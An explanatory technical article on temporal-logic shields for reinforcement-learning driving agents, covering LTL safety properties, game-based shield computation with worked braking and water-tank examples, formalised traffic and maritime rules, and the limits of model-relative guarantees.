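# Temporal-logic shields for driving agents trained by reinforcement learning

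## What is a shield, and what does it promise a learned driver?

A shield is a small program that keeps a learned driving agent from taking actions that could lead it to break a rule. Engineers write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They also describe the car and the traffic around it in a simplified model, and an algorithm computes the shield from the rules and the model. The agent can be a neural network whose workings nobody understands, because the shield deals only with its actions. The idea is attractive because it offers a mathematical proof that the car will obey the rules, but the proof is about a finite model, and a real car moves continuously among other road users.

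### Learning to drive by reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. For example, an agent driving a car on a straight road might choose one of three actions every half-second: brake, keep its speed or accelerate. The state is the situation at that moment, such as the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle in front and the colour of the next traffic light. After each action, the state changes and the agent receives a numerical reward, perhaps a small positive one for progress and a large negative one for a collision. A policy assigns an action to every state. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward on average, usually with a discount so that later rewards count less than immediate ones.

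The standard mathematical frame for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it by a finite set of states with one starting state, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Driving fits this definition loosely. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a finite set of actions but lets the state vary continuously, as positions and speeds do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the Markov assumption suits the car's own motion better than it suits the behaviour of other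 drivers.

Learning by trial and error takes far more trials than anyone could safely run on real roads, so developers train driving agents in simulators. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites the simulator Gigaflow, whose developers reported an average of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). An average from simulated traffic does not guarantee that the agent will avoid any particular kind of incident.

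### Why a penalty for crashing is not enough

Attaching a large negative reward to crashes, the obvious way to make such an agent safe, has two weaknesses. During training, the car has to hit something before the agent can learn from the penalty. After training, the agent has learned to maximise its average reward, which a rare crash barely lowers.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors use overtaking to show why a crash penalty may not be enough to make a learned driver safe. Suppose a completed overtake earns +1 and staying behind earns −1. A cautious policy completes 95 overtakes in 100 and a reckless one completes 99, so the reckless policy earns 0.08 more per attempt. If it also crashes once in 10,000 attempts, a crash penalty of 100 lowers its average reward by only 0.01, so it still earns more than the cautious policy. In this made-up case, the penalty would have to exceed about 800 for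 the cautious policy to earn more. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues argue that, in general, holding the probability of an accident down to *p* requires a penalty much larger than 1/*p*. For a target of one in a billion, the penalty would have to be far more than a billion.

Penalties that large make learning fail. The variance of the total reward grows roughly as *p* times *r* squared, so a few enormous penalties obscure the differences between ordinary drives, which all score between −1 and 1. The agent would also need about a billion drives, on average, to have its first accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard limits belong outside the learned part of the system. In their design, a conventional, non-learning planner turns the learned policy's goals into a trajectory and enforces the limits as it does so.

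Published reward functions have not come close to the penalties that this argument calls for. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that simply stays parked. They could do the sum for nine reward functions from the research literature, and seven of them scored the crash higher. None of the nine demanded safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

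One reason for such leniency is that a heavy penalty can teach a half-trained agent that the best policy is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. That would fix many of these reward functions, but the agent would still be maximising an average. The basic approach is still in use. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), for example, rewards the car for completing its route and heavily penalises collisions and road departures.

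Researchers have tried reshaping the reward, adding a separate cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions as the agent runs. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls the last approach "shielding".

### Rules and models that a program can check

A program that blocks unsafe actions needs an exact account of "unsafe". Linear temporal logic, or LTL, supplies the language. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, the step-by-step record of a drive, and it adds four main operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

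- X, "next": X brake is true if the car brakes at the next step.
- G, "always": G slow is true if the car is slow at every step from now on.
- F, "eventually": F arrive is true if the car arrives at some point.
- U, "until": wait U green is true if the light does turn green and the car waits at every step before that.

A simple traffic rule then reads G(red → ¬enter): at every step, if the light is red, the car does not enter the junction.

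This rule is a safety property: any drive that violates it does so at a definite step, and nothing the car does afterwards can undo the violation. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property. No finite record of a drive can prove that it was violated, because the car might still arrive later. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) explains that a shield that interferes as late as possible would therefore put off enforcing such a property forever. For this reason, shields mostly enforce safety properties. Adding a deadline turns arrival into a safety property, because "the car arrives within 30 minutes" is definitely violated if the car has not arrived when the 30 minutes are up.

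Every safety property in LTL has a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the events of the drive one by one and enters an error state once the car has broken the rule. The red-light rule needs only a normal state and an error state. A rule that requires the car to stand still for three steps at a stop sign needs a few more states to count the steps.

The rule alone does not determine when a shield should act. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which obeys the rule against going over the edge until the last metre but loses its chance of stopping long before. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Another half-second at the same speed uses up 10 metres, so "keep speed" is safe only with at least 50 metres left. Calculating that distance requires a model of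 how the car moves.

A shield relies on an abstraction, a finite model that merges many real states into one. It might record the distance to the cliff as a band, such as "50 to 60 metres", instead of an exact figure. A label is the part of the driving state that the shield observes, such as a distance band or the colour of a light. For each situation and action, the abstraction lists what may happen next, but it needs no probabilities. The list must include everything that the real car and the real traffic can do. Such an abstraction is called an over-approximation because it may also allow things that never happen.

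The surplus stops the agent from taking some safe actions. The car needs a little over 54 metres to accelerate safely towards the cliff at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. A shield that observes only that the distance is between 50 and 60 metres must forbid this even at 58 metres, where it would be safe.

### The promise and its condition

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a specification and an abstraction of the real system by solving a game in which the traffic plays against the car. They prove that the shielded car will never break the specification, during training or after it, if the specification is made up of safety properties, the abstraction allows everything the real system can do, and the car starts in a situation from which it can still obey the rules.

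The shield's protection does not depend on how good the agent is, so a network with random weights at the start of training is as well protected as a fully trained one. The shield always has at least one safe action to allow in any situation the car can reach.

The proof also establishes minimal interference: the shield forbids an action only if, under the model, it could lead to a violation that the car can no longer avoid. For every forbidden action, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, but where the action carries a real chance of violation whatever the agent does next. A shield with no better information has to block it. Interference is minimal only relative to the model, so the coarse bands still make the shield restrict the car at 58 metres more than necessary.

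The same proof shows that the guarantee ends once the real world does something the model excludes. The shield tracks two automata in parallel, one for the rules and one for the model, and the rule automaton can reach its error state only after such an event has put the model automaton in its own error state. In the basic construction, the shield then stops restricting the agent, because the algorithm counts every such situation as won. For example, the guarantee no longer holds once a lorry ahead brakes harder than the model permits.

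So the promise rests on three parts, and each can fail while the others are in perfect order.

A shield enforces only the rules in its specification. A rule about red lights, for example, does not protect a cyclist on an open road. A car that never leaves its parking space also satisfies most safety specifications, so any progress has to come from the agent and its reward.

The model has to allow for everything that the car and other road users can do, and the labels have to be right. If the camera mistakes a red light for a green one, the shield's computation will be correct only for a green light. Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 review that a shield can keep the car out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

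The computation is the algorithm that turns the specification and model into a shield, together with the code that runs it. It is the most reliable of the three, since the methods for solving such games are well established and the proof of correctness applies to them directly. The model is the weak point. Alshiekh and colleagues say that needing a model is the main downside of their approach, but they argue that this is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the situation, as they seem to in driving.

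### From traffic lights to cars

Shields began as a way to handle hardware designs too complex to verify. Engineers could already use model checking, which proves that a finished design meets its specification but often fails on large designs. They could also use reactive synthesis, which generates a correct design but needs a complete specification, and writing one can be as hard as building the design by hand. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed enforcing only a few critical properties by attaching a shield, a component that monitors the design's inputs and outputs and corrects wrong outputs immediately.

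Bloem and colleagues use the example of a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may handle sensors and rush hours in elaborate ways, but the shield ensures that the two roads never have green together, that both turn red for an emergency vehicle, and that both are red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. Certifying the system against these properties requires checking only the shield, or the procedure that generates it. Earlier methods of enforcing rules at run time halted a program at the first violation, or delayed its actions until they had proved safe. Bloem and colleagues rejected both methods for hardware that has to produce an output at every step, and a car at speed has much the same constraint.

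The traffic-light shield needs no model of the world because its rules are about the lights, which the shield sets. A car's rules are about distances and collisions, which the brake pedal affects only through physics and other people's behaviour. When Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning, they therefore added the abstraction, and the shield's promise now depends on it. Their 2017 paper describes both shields that offer the agent a list of safe actions and shields that replace an unsafe choice. The shorter version they presented at the AAAI conference in 2018 covers only replacement. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method that relies on a theorem prover, and control engineers had long studied supervisors that disable some of a lower-level controller's actions.

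The 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM* is an insiders' account, because Könighofer and Bloem helped write the founding papers. They and their co-authors call shielding "principled and effective" and report that it often speeds up learning. In one of their demonstrations, a simulated delivery drone had to avoid a second drone that was trying to hit it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent, but the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

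Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that every guarantee is relative to the model. A restrictive shield can also slow learning, because an agent sometimes learns something useful from unsafe states. Current methods cope with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Absolute safety may also be too much to ask when others behave very irregularly, so the review turns to probabilistic shields, which block only actions whose computed risk exceeds a threshold. In a second demonstration, with gusts of wind, a shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone on the longest route. The drone received more reward when the shield accepted a risk of 3 or 5 per cent. Könighofer and colleagues leave open how to obtain a reliable model and how to keep a guarantee valid while the world changes. They describe the work on robots and self-driving cars so far as first steps.

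Shielding has spread slowly outside the field that invented it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the expertise in formal methods that shielding requires and the work of building the models. To make shielding easier, it provides an extended version of Tempest, a program that computes shields, along with ready-made models. Those models describe Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds, so a team that wanted to shield a car would still have to build its own model of traffic.

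## Which driving rules can a shield enforce?

A shield can enforce any driving rule that an automaton can check step by step, provided the car always has a way to obey it in the modelled traffic. Simple rules about lights and lanes usually qualify. Traffic law is harder to enforce because it relies on vague terms and exceptions, and its rules sometimes conflict. A shield usually cannot ensure that the car reaches its destination.

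### From a rule to an automaton

Suppose a car chooses an action every half-second, and its engineers want it to obey three rules:

- Never enter a junction on red: G(red → ¬enter).
- After a lane change, start no other for three steps: G(change → X ¬change ∧ XX ¬change ∧ XXX ¬change).
- Never stay in the oncoming lane for more than *n* steps. For *n* = 3, this is G ¬(oncoming ∧ X oncoming ∧ XX oncoming ∧ XXX oncoming).

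XX means "two steps from now", and "change" is true only at the step where a lane change begins. The third formula rules out four steps in a row in the oncoming lane. Alshiekh and colleagues stack "next" operators in the same way for a water tank whose valve must keep its new setting for three seconds after each switch.

An algorithm then translates each formula into a safety automaton. The one for the lane-change rule has an error state and four counting states, numbered by how many more steps the car has to wait before changing lanes. It starts in state 0 and stays there while the car keeps its lane. A lane change moves it to state 3. Each step without another lane change then lowers the state by one until it reaches 0, when the car may change lanes again. A lane change in state 3, 2 or 1 moves the automaton to the error state permanently. For example, if the car changes lanes at step 10,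 it may not do so again until step 14.

The automaton for the oncoming lane counts up by one for each step the car spends in that lane. The count resets to 0 when the car leaves the lane, and the automaton enters the error state if the count exceeds *n*. With *n* = 10, which gives the car five seconds to overtake, the automaton needs 11 counting states. To enforce all three rules together, the shield tracks the combination of their states. The red-light rule has only one normal state, so there are at most 1 × 4 × 11 = 44 combinations besides the error state. Each further counting rule multiplies this maximum by its own number of counting states.

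Under the general definition in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a safety property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise all its "bad prefixes". A bad prefix is a finite record of a drive that already violates the property, however the drive continues. Every safety property in LTL is regular, and so are some that LTL cannot express.

Counting rules also affect what the agent needs to observe. The road can look the same one step and ten steps after a lane change, but the car is allowed to change lanes again only in the second case. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore give the agent the automaton's state along with the environment's state. They point out that a policy based only on the environment's state may be unable to meet the safety requirement or may earn less reward than it could.

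### Why a parked car can pass

"Eventually reach the exit", written F exit, is a liveness property. It has no bad prefix, so a safety shield can never use it to forbid an action.

Requiring the car to reach the exit within a deadline, such as 600 steps (five minutes), would be a safety property, but it might be one that no shield can enforce. A shield can guarantee it only if the car can arrive on time whatever the modelled traffic does. If the model allows a traffic jam to last five minutes, no such shield exists. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore use the shield to enforce the correct lane, the red lights and the speed limit, while the agent learns to arrive quickly and smoothly.

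A car that stands still forever therefore satisfies all three example rules, unless it is in the oncoming lane. A shield can also force a car to stand still. Krasowski (2024) warns in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* that engineers have to specify even collision avoidance tightly. Otherwise, the method may be able to verify only trivial actions, such as standing still at an urban junction.

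The law restricts standing still in some places. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for German motorway rules. One forbids a car to stop unless it is in congestion or the vehicle in front is standing, and another forbids it to impede traffic by driving too slowly. With the paper's numbers, a car on an empty stretch without a speed limit has to drive faster than about 78 kilometres per hour.

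Both are safety properties, so a shield could in principle enforce them. But stopping is often the only action sure to avoid a collision, and the first formula forbids it even in front of a fallen tree. A shield that enforced this formula as written, together with a rule against collisions, could leave the agent with no permitted action.

### What traffic law adds

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) explain in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that the basic difficulty is relating a car's positions, speeds and accelerations to legal terms such as "maintaining safe distance". They first wrote the rules as abstract formulas, then gave each vague term an exact meaning and checked that step with a theorem prover.

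Maierhofer and colleagues worked from the German road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then translated it into logic. The formulas combine predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "in the same lane". A program evaluates the predicates from positions and speeds and passes on only the answers, which could also serve as a shield's labels.

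For the safe distance, they use

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* − *w*² / 2*b* + *vt*

where *v* is the car's speed, *a* its strongest braking and *t* its reaction time, while *w* and *b* are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle in front. They set *a* to 10 metres per second squared, *b* to 10.5 and *t* to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second, the safe distance is then about 11 metres. If the car could brake at only 8 metres per second squared, it would be about 22 metres. A shield would enforce either figure equally strictly, so someone has to justify the numbers before a proof about "safe distance" means much.

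The safe-distance rule also needs an exception because another driver may cut in and leave too small a gap. The formula therefore gives the car three seconds to restore a safe distance. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* similarly writes exceptions into the "if" part of a rule.

Shields depend on such exceptions. Without this one, any driver could make the car break the rule by cutting in, and no shield could prevent it.

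The three-second allowance calls for a logic with time bounds. Metric temporal logic attaches an interval to each operator, so a formula can refer to a cut-in "within the last three seconds". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) uses plain LTL, which has no clock. If the time step is fixed, engineers can still count steps in LTL, as in the lane-change rule, but they have to rewrite the formula whenever the step changes, because three seconds is six steps of half a second or 30 steps of a tenth. Signal temporal logic works directly on measured quantities such as speed, and it also gives a "robustness" value, which measures how clearly the car satisfies or violates a rule. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, counts robustness values as an advantage of temporal logic, although a basic shield needs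 only a yes-or-no result.

Simple rules can become complicated at junctions. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extends the red-light rule to separate lights for each turning direction. It also forbids a car to cross on yellow if it could have stopped without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, a car needs about 28 metres to stop that gently, so a car closer than that when the light changes may drive on. The rule does not apply to a right turn at a light with a green-arrow sign, where a car may turn on red after stopping.

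Their other rules cover stop signs, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. At a stop sign, the car must stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. Giving way means not "endangering" the other vehicle, which they define by whether that vehicle has to brake and by gaps of 1 second and half a second between the two vehicles occupying the same space. They leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police officers' signals, so a shield built from these formulas alone would have no rules about them. They also assume that the car has a clear view of the junction.

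Rules can also conflict. For example, the motorway rules forbid hard braking without a reason, so a shield that brakes hard whenever a situation is uncertain could break the law. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification of Timed Automata* (2022) proposes running the automata for different rules in parallel to find such conflicts in advance. Engineers can also rank the rules and relax the lower ones when necessary. They can build the ranking into the specification before they compute the shield, or let the system repair the specification while the car is driving.

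Human drivers often break these rules. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their motorway formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63 per cent kept the safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit and only 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. A car whose shield enforced all the rules would therefore drive differently from most of the traffic around it. Every recorded vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, but the recordings lasted only seconds and contained no situation that tested those rules.

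### Traffic rules as a mask for ships

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) applied a set of legal rules written in temporal logic to a learning agent. The agent steers a simulated container ship that meets one other motor vessel. An action mask blocks every action the rules forbid, so the system works like a preemptive shield, which is placed before the agent and offers it only safe actions. The program works out the permitted actions during the voyage, whereas Alshiekh and colleagues solve a game in advance.

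The international collision regulations distinguish between crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. A ship that has to give way must make a clear turn, and one that has the right of way must keep its course and speed. In the formulas, the ship giving way has 130 seconds to make the turn and 200 seconds to get off the collision course. These deadlines turn "eventually give way" into a safety property. An emergency rule overrides all the others, and the duty to give way overrides the duty to keep course.

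Krasowski and Althoff put the rules and their ranking into a statechart, a kind of state machine, with six states:

- When no rule applies, the agent may choose any regular action.
- When the ship has the right of way, the only permitted action is to keep course and speed.
- Three states cover giving way, one for each kind of encounter. Here, the program searches for turns of at least 20 degrees that lead to a safe manoeuvre, assuming that the other vessel keeps its course and speed.
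- In an emergency, a separate controller takes over.

The program detects emergencies without assuming that the other vessel will behave predictably. It uses set-based prediction, which calculates every position the vessel could reach in the next 180 seconds within fixed limits on speed and acceleration. If that region overlaps the path the ship would take by keeping its course and speed, the statechart enters the emergency state. Even with acceleration limited to 0.045 metres per second squared, in three minutes the vessel could end up about 730 metres from where a steady course would have taken it.

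The agent chose among 49 actions, most of them combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Krasowski and Althoff built 2,000 encounters, used 70 per cent of them for training and kept the rest for testing. They compared a baseline agent, which received a penalty for collisions, with a "rule-reward" agent, whose reward also favoured obeying the regulations, and a "safe" agent, which had the same reward and the mask. They trained each type ten times. The test results were:

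| Agent | Mask | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rule-reward | None | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Baseline | Added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule-reward | Added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Safe | During and after training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The safe agent's success rate was about four percentage points lower than the rule-reward agent's, but the safe agent never collided or broke a rule, even during training. Adding the mask only after training roughly halved the success rate. Krasowski and Althoff think this is because the mask led those agents into situations they had rarely or never explored. On 49 easier encounters from recorded traffic off the US coast, adding the mask after training lowered the success rate by only a few points.

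The proof does not cover all the zeros in the table. Krasowski and Althoff proved that the statechart follows the ranked rules and that the mask permits only compliant actions. They could not verify the emergency manoeuvre, because the regulations do not define what it means to minimise the risk of collision. The absence of collisions is therefore an experimental result. In the encounters they built, the other vessel could fail to give way, but it held a nearly constant course and speed. They also tuned the time limits by hand, without proving that the ship can always satisfy the rules.

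A road would be harder in several ways. The study allows only two vessels because, with three, the regulations can require a ship to keep its course for one vessel and turn for another. A car meets many road users at once. It also has far less time and space. The ship's agent acts every 10 seconds on open water, whereas a car that can accelerate or brake at 10 metres per second squared may be 45 metres from where a steady speed would have taken it after three seconds. A program that treated every overlap with the area a car could reach as an emergency would rarely let the agent drive in dense traffic. The ship's program also receives the other vessel's position and speed without measurement error.

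Methods for cars have an advantage over methods for ships because they can often fall back on a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place, and a program can verify this fallback. The maritime regulations define no such state. Krasowski's dissertation also contains two studies of cars, on lane changing and urban driving, but groups them under collision avoidance rather than temporal-logic rules.

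### Traffic rules as a reward

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses formal traffic rules to guide a car without forbidding any action. It takes two of the German motorway rules, on safe distance and on passing vehicles to the left, and adds one that keeps the car in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign. The robustness of each rule and a bonus for progress make up the reward used to train a "critic", a network that estimates future reward. A conventional planner then uses the critic's estimates to choose among possible trajectories.

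The aim is to help a planner that looks only two seconds ahead. Such a planner may start to overtake a long lorry and detect the sign too late to return to the right-hand lane. In one motorway scene with an added sign, the critic's estimates began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, earlier in the left lane than in the right. The comparison planner's rule check reacted at 50 metres. The critic may have responded earlier partly because it had better information, since it received the distance to the sign from 100 metres away. Its estimates for the rule on passing were unstable.

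Huang and colleagues judge their method by learning curves and maps of the critic's estimates, but do not report how often the car broke a rule. They rank the three rules by importance but train a separate critic for each, so anyone who combines the critics has to choose weights. With a weighted sum, enough progress can make up for a small violation. The rule-reward ship still broke the rules more than twice per encounter, which shows how much this trade-off can matter.

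A shield could also prevent the late overtaking manoeuvre if its model included the sign, because it would forbid the car to start overtaking when it might not be able to return in time. A reward is useful for choosing the best of the permitted moments to pull in, which the shield would not help with. Krasowski and Althoff's safe agent had both the mask and the rule-based reward.

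## How is a shield computed from a rule and a model of traffic?

An algorithm computes the shield by treating the drive as a game between the car and everything around it. It works backwards from the states in which the car has broken the rule and discards every state from which the surroundings could force a violation. The shield then allows only actions that keep the car in the remaining states.

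### The game

Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from the safety automaton and the model automaton, which enters an error state when something happens that the model excludes. Each state of the game pairs a state of one automaton with a state of the other, so the four counting states of the lane-change rule can make the game four times as large.

The agent plays against the "environment", which stands for other road users, the road surface and anything else the agent does not control. In each round, starting from state *g*, the environment chooses a label *l* and the agent responds with an action *a*. The next state is δ(*g*, *l*, *a*). The agent wins if the game stays forever inside a set *F* of safe states. *F* contains every state in which the car has not broken the rule or the model automaton is in error.

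A car speeding towards a cliff is still in *F* until it goes over, so the algorithm has to find the winning region *W*: the states from which the agent can stay in *F* forever, whatever the environment does. *W* is the largest set that satisfies

*W* = *F* ∩ {*g* : for every label *l* there is an action *a* with δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}

Because *W* appears on both sides, the algorithm computes it in rounds, starting with *F*. In each round, it removes every state in which some label would leave the agent with no action leading back into the current set. Removing one state can make others fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats until a round removes nothing. With finitely many states, it must stop. *GenSys* (2021) runs the same procedure on infinite sets of states, represented by formulas, but the procedure may then never finish.

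Once the algorithm has *W*, the shield takes one more pass. In state *g*, after observing label *l*, a preemptive shield offers the agent the actions

λ(*g*, *l*) = {*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}

A post-posed shield, which is placed after the agent, uses the same set. It lets through any action in the set and replaces any other action with one from the set.

### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle. The model divides the road into cells of 5 metres and time into steps of 1 second. The distance is the number of free cells in front of the car, from 0 to 10, and the speed *v* is 0 to 3 cells per step, so the top speed is 54 kilometres per hour. That makes 11 × 4 = 44 states, plus one for a crash.

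At each step, the agent lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, within the limits. The car then moves as many cells as its new speed, and it crashes if there are not enough free cells. The rule is G ¬crash. (A real car loses speed gradually, so the distances below are exact only for the model.)

The obstacle never moves, so the environment has no real choice here. The algorithm removes a state if all the agent's actions lead to a crash or to a state it has already removed:

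| Round | States removed (distance, speed) | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 44 |
| 1 | (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 3) | 41 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | 40 |
| 3 | none | 40 |

In round 1, the algorithm removes distance 0 at speed 2, because the car can slow down only to speed 1 and crashes if it has no free cell. It also removes distances 0 and 1 at speed 3, because the car can slow down only to speed 2 and crashes with fewer than two free cells. In round 2, it removes distance 2 at speed 3, because braking there leads to distance 0 at speed 2, which round 1 removed, and every other action crashes the car at once. Distance 3 at speed 3 remains, because braking takes the car to distance 1 at speed 2, then to distance 0 at speed 1, and then to a stop.

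A formula gives the same result. A car braking from speed *v* moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of *v*(*v* − 1)/2 cells. A state is therefore winning if and only if the distance is at least that total, and 4 of the 44 states are lost.

At distance 5 and speed 2, braking leads to distance 4 at speed 1, and keeping the speed leads to distance 3 at speed 2. Both of these states are winning. Accelerating leads to distance 2 at speed 3, which is lost, so the shield forbids only acceleration. Accelerating would not cause a crash in that step, but the car would crash one or two steps later whatever the agent did.

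The complete shield fits into a small table:

| Distance (cells) | Highest speed allowed for the next step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 1 |
| 3–5 | 2 |
| 6–10 | 3 |

This shield intervenes late. At distance 6 and speed 2, it lets the car accelerate. For the next three steps it allows only braking, and the car stops with no free cell left. To give passengers a smoother ride, either the agent has to learn to drive more smoothly from the reward, or the engineers have to add a rule.

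The environment has more possible moves in Alshiekh and colleagues' worked example of a water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, raising the level from 93 to 99. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it for three seconds could lower the level by 3 litres. The game has 602 states, and the program computed a shield for it in less than a second.

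The algorithm treats likely and unlikely events alike. If the obstacle were a stopped van that nearly always drove off in time, the shield would still forbid accelerating at distance 5 and speed 2, because the van might stay where it is.

### Why the proofs work

The proof that a shielded car never breaks the rule, provided the model is an over-approximation, is by induction. The drive starts in *W*. By the equation for *W*, in any state of *W* and for every label, at least one action leads back into *W*, so the shield never blocks every action. The shield allows only actions that lead back into *W*, so the next state is also in *W*, whichever one the agent picks. The game therefore never leaves *W*, which lies inside *F*. Because the model is an over-approximation, the model automaton never enters its error state, so the car never breaks the rule.

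To prove minimal interference, we must first show that the algorithm never discards a state from which the agent could have won. The standard reason, given in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014), is that the opponent can force an error within *i* steps from any state the algorithm marks as lost by round *i*. For example, the algorithm discards distance 2 at speed 3 in round 2, and from that state the car crashes within two steps.

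So for every forbidden action, the environment has a plan that forces a violation within some number of steps *n*. Real traffic might never follow such a plan, but Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment for their proof that picks uniformly at random from everything the model allows next. If the model allows at most *k* possibilities at each step, this environment follows the plan by chance with probability at least 1/*k*ⁿ. With 10 possibilities and 6 steps, that bound is one in a million, which is still too high for an absolute guarantee. The shield therefore interferes as little as possible for a shield that uses the same specification, labels and model and tolerates no risk.

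### When no shield exists

A specification is realizable if the starting state lies in the winning region. In the braking example, it is realizable for a car that starts at distance 3 and speed 3, but not for one that starts one cell closer. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that tests realizability for safety games. It relies on a classical theorem that one of the two players can always force a win. If the agent cannot force a win, the environment has a winning strategy, which a program can print to explain what goes wrong.

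A state is lost if something the model allows could force a crash from it. The crash is certain only where the model leaves the environment no choice, as with the stationary obstacle. Suppose instead that the obstacle is a van that may roll backwards one cell per step, and that the car cannot reverse. Every state is then lost, because even a car standing still with ten free cells ahead may be hit after eleven steps. Although most vans do not roll backwards, the algorithm discards all 44 states and no shield exists.

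Engineers can narrow the model by assuming that the van rolls back at most one cell. A shield then exists again, but the car needs one more free cell than before until the van has rolled. For example, the car may no longer accelerate at distance 6 and speed 2. The shield's guarantee now holds only if the van's handbrake keeps it from rolling farther than one cell.

The model may also be too coarse. If the engineers merge the distance cells in pairs (0–1, 2–3 and so on), six of the original 44 states are lost instead of four. A car at distance 3 and speed 3 becomes lost because the coarse model treats distances 2 and 3 as the same. Brenguier and colleagues prove that if the controller wins the game on such an abstraction, it also wins on the detailed model. The reverse does not hold, so "unrealizable" may only mean that the engineers need smaller cells.

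Otherwise, they have to relax the rule, which is the practical remedy Könighofer and colleagues suggest. Standard algorithms offer little help with a lost starting state. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) complain that these algorithms only report "unrealizable", when a system that obeyed the rule whenever the environment allowed it to would be far more useful.

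### What happens outside the model

The game has to count every model error as a win for the agent because the environment may choose any label at any time, including impossible ones. If impossible labels counted as losses for the agent, the environment could win from every state by choosing one, and no shield would exist. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. Alechina and Logan call this way of counting a "debatable choice" in their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*.

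In the braking example, suppose the car at distance 5 and speed 2 keeps its speed. The model predicts distance 3, but the sensor reports 4, perhaps because the wheels slipped, so the model automaton enters its error state. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such states into one "paradise" state, which the game never leaves. From then on the shield allows every action, even accelerating at distance 1. It gives no warning, but engineers could easily add one because the shield's state shows that the model has failed.

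A gap in the model can be just as harmful. Suppose an engineer lists no outcome for accelerating from speed 2 at distance 2, because a car with two free cells cannot move three. The model automaton then enters its error state whatever label comes next. The algorithm counts that as a win, so the shield allows an action that causes an immediate crash. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a check for a closely related fault. The check searches a game for positions from which the system can force the environment to violate an assumption.

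Bloem and colleagues compare a system that wins this way to a coach who promises a victory if no player is injured, and then injures one. A car could do the same if its model included the assumption that the driver behind always keeps 10 metres away, because the car could make that assumption false by braking hard. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) therefore accepts an assumption only if the system cannot make it false.

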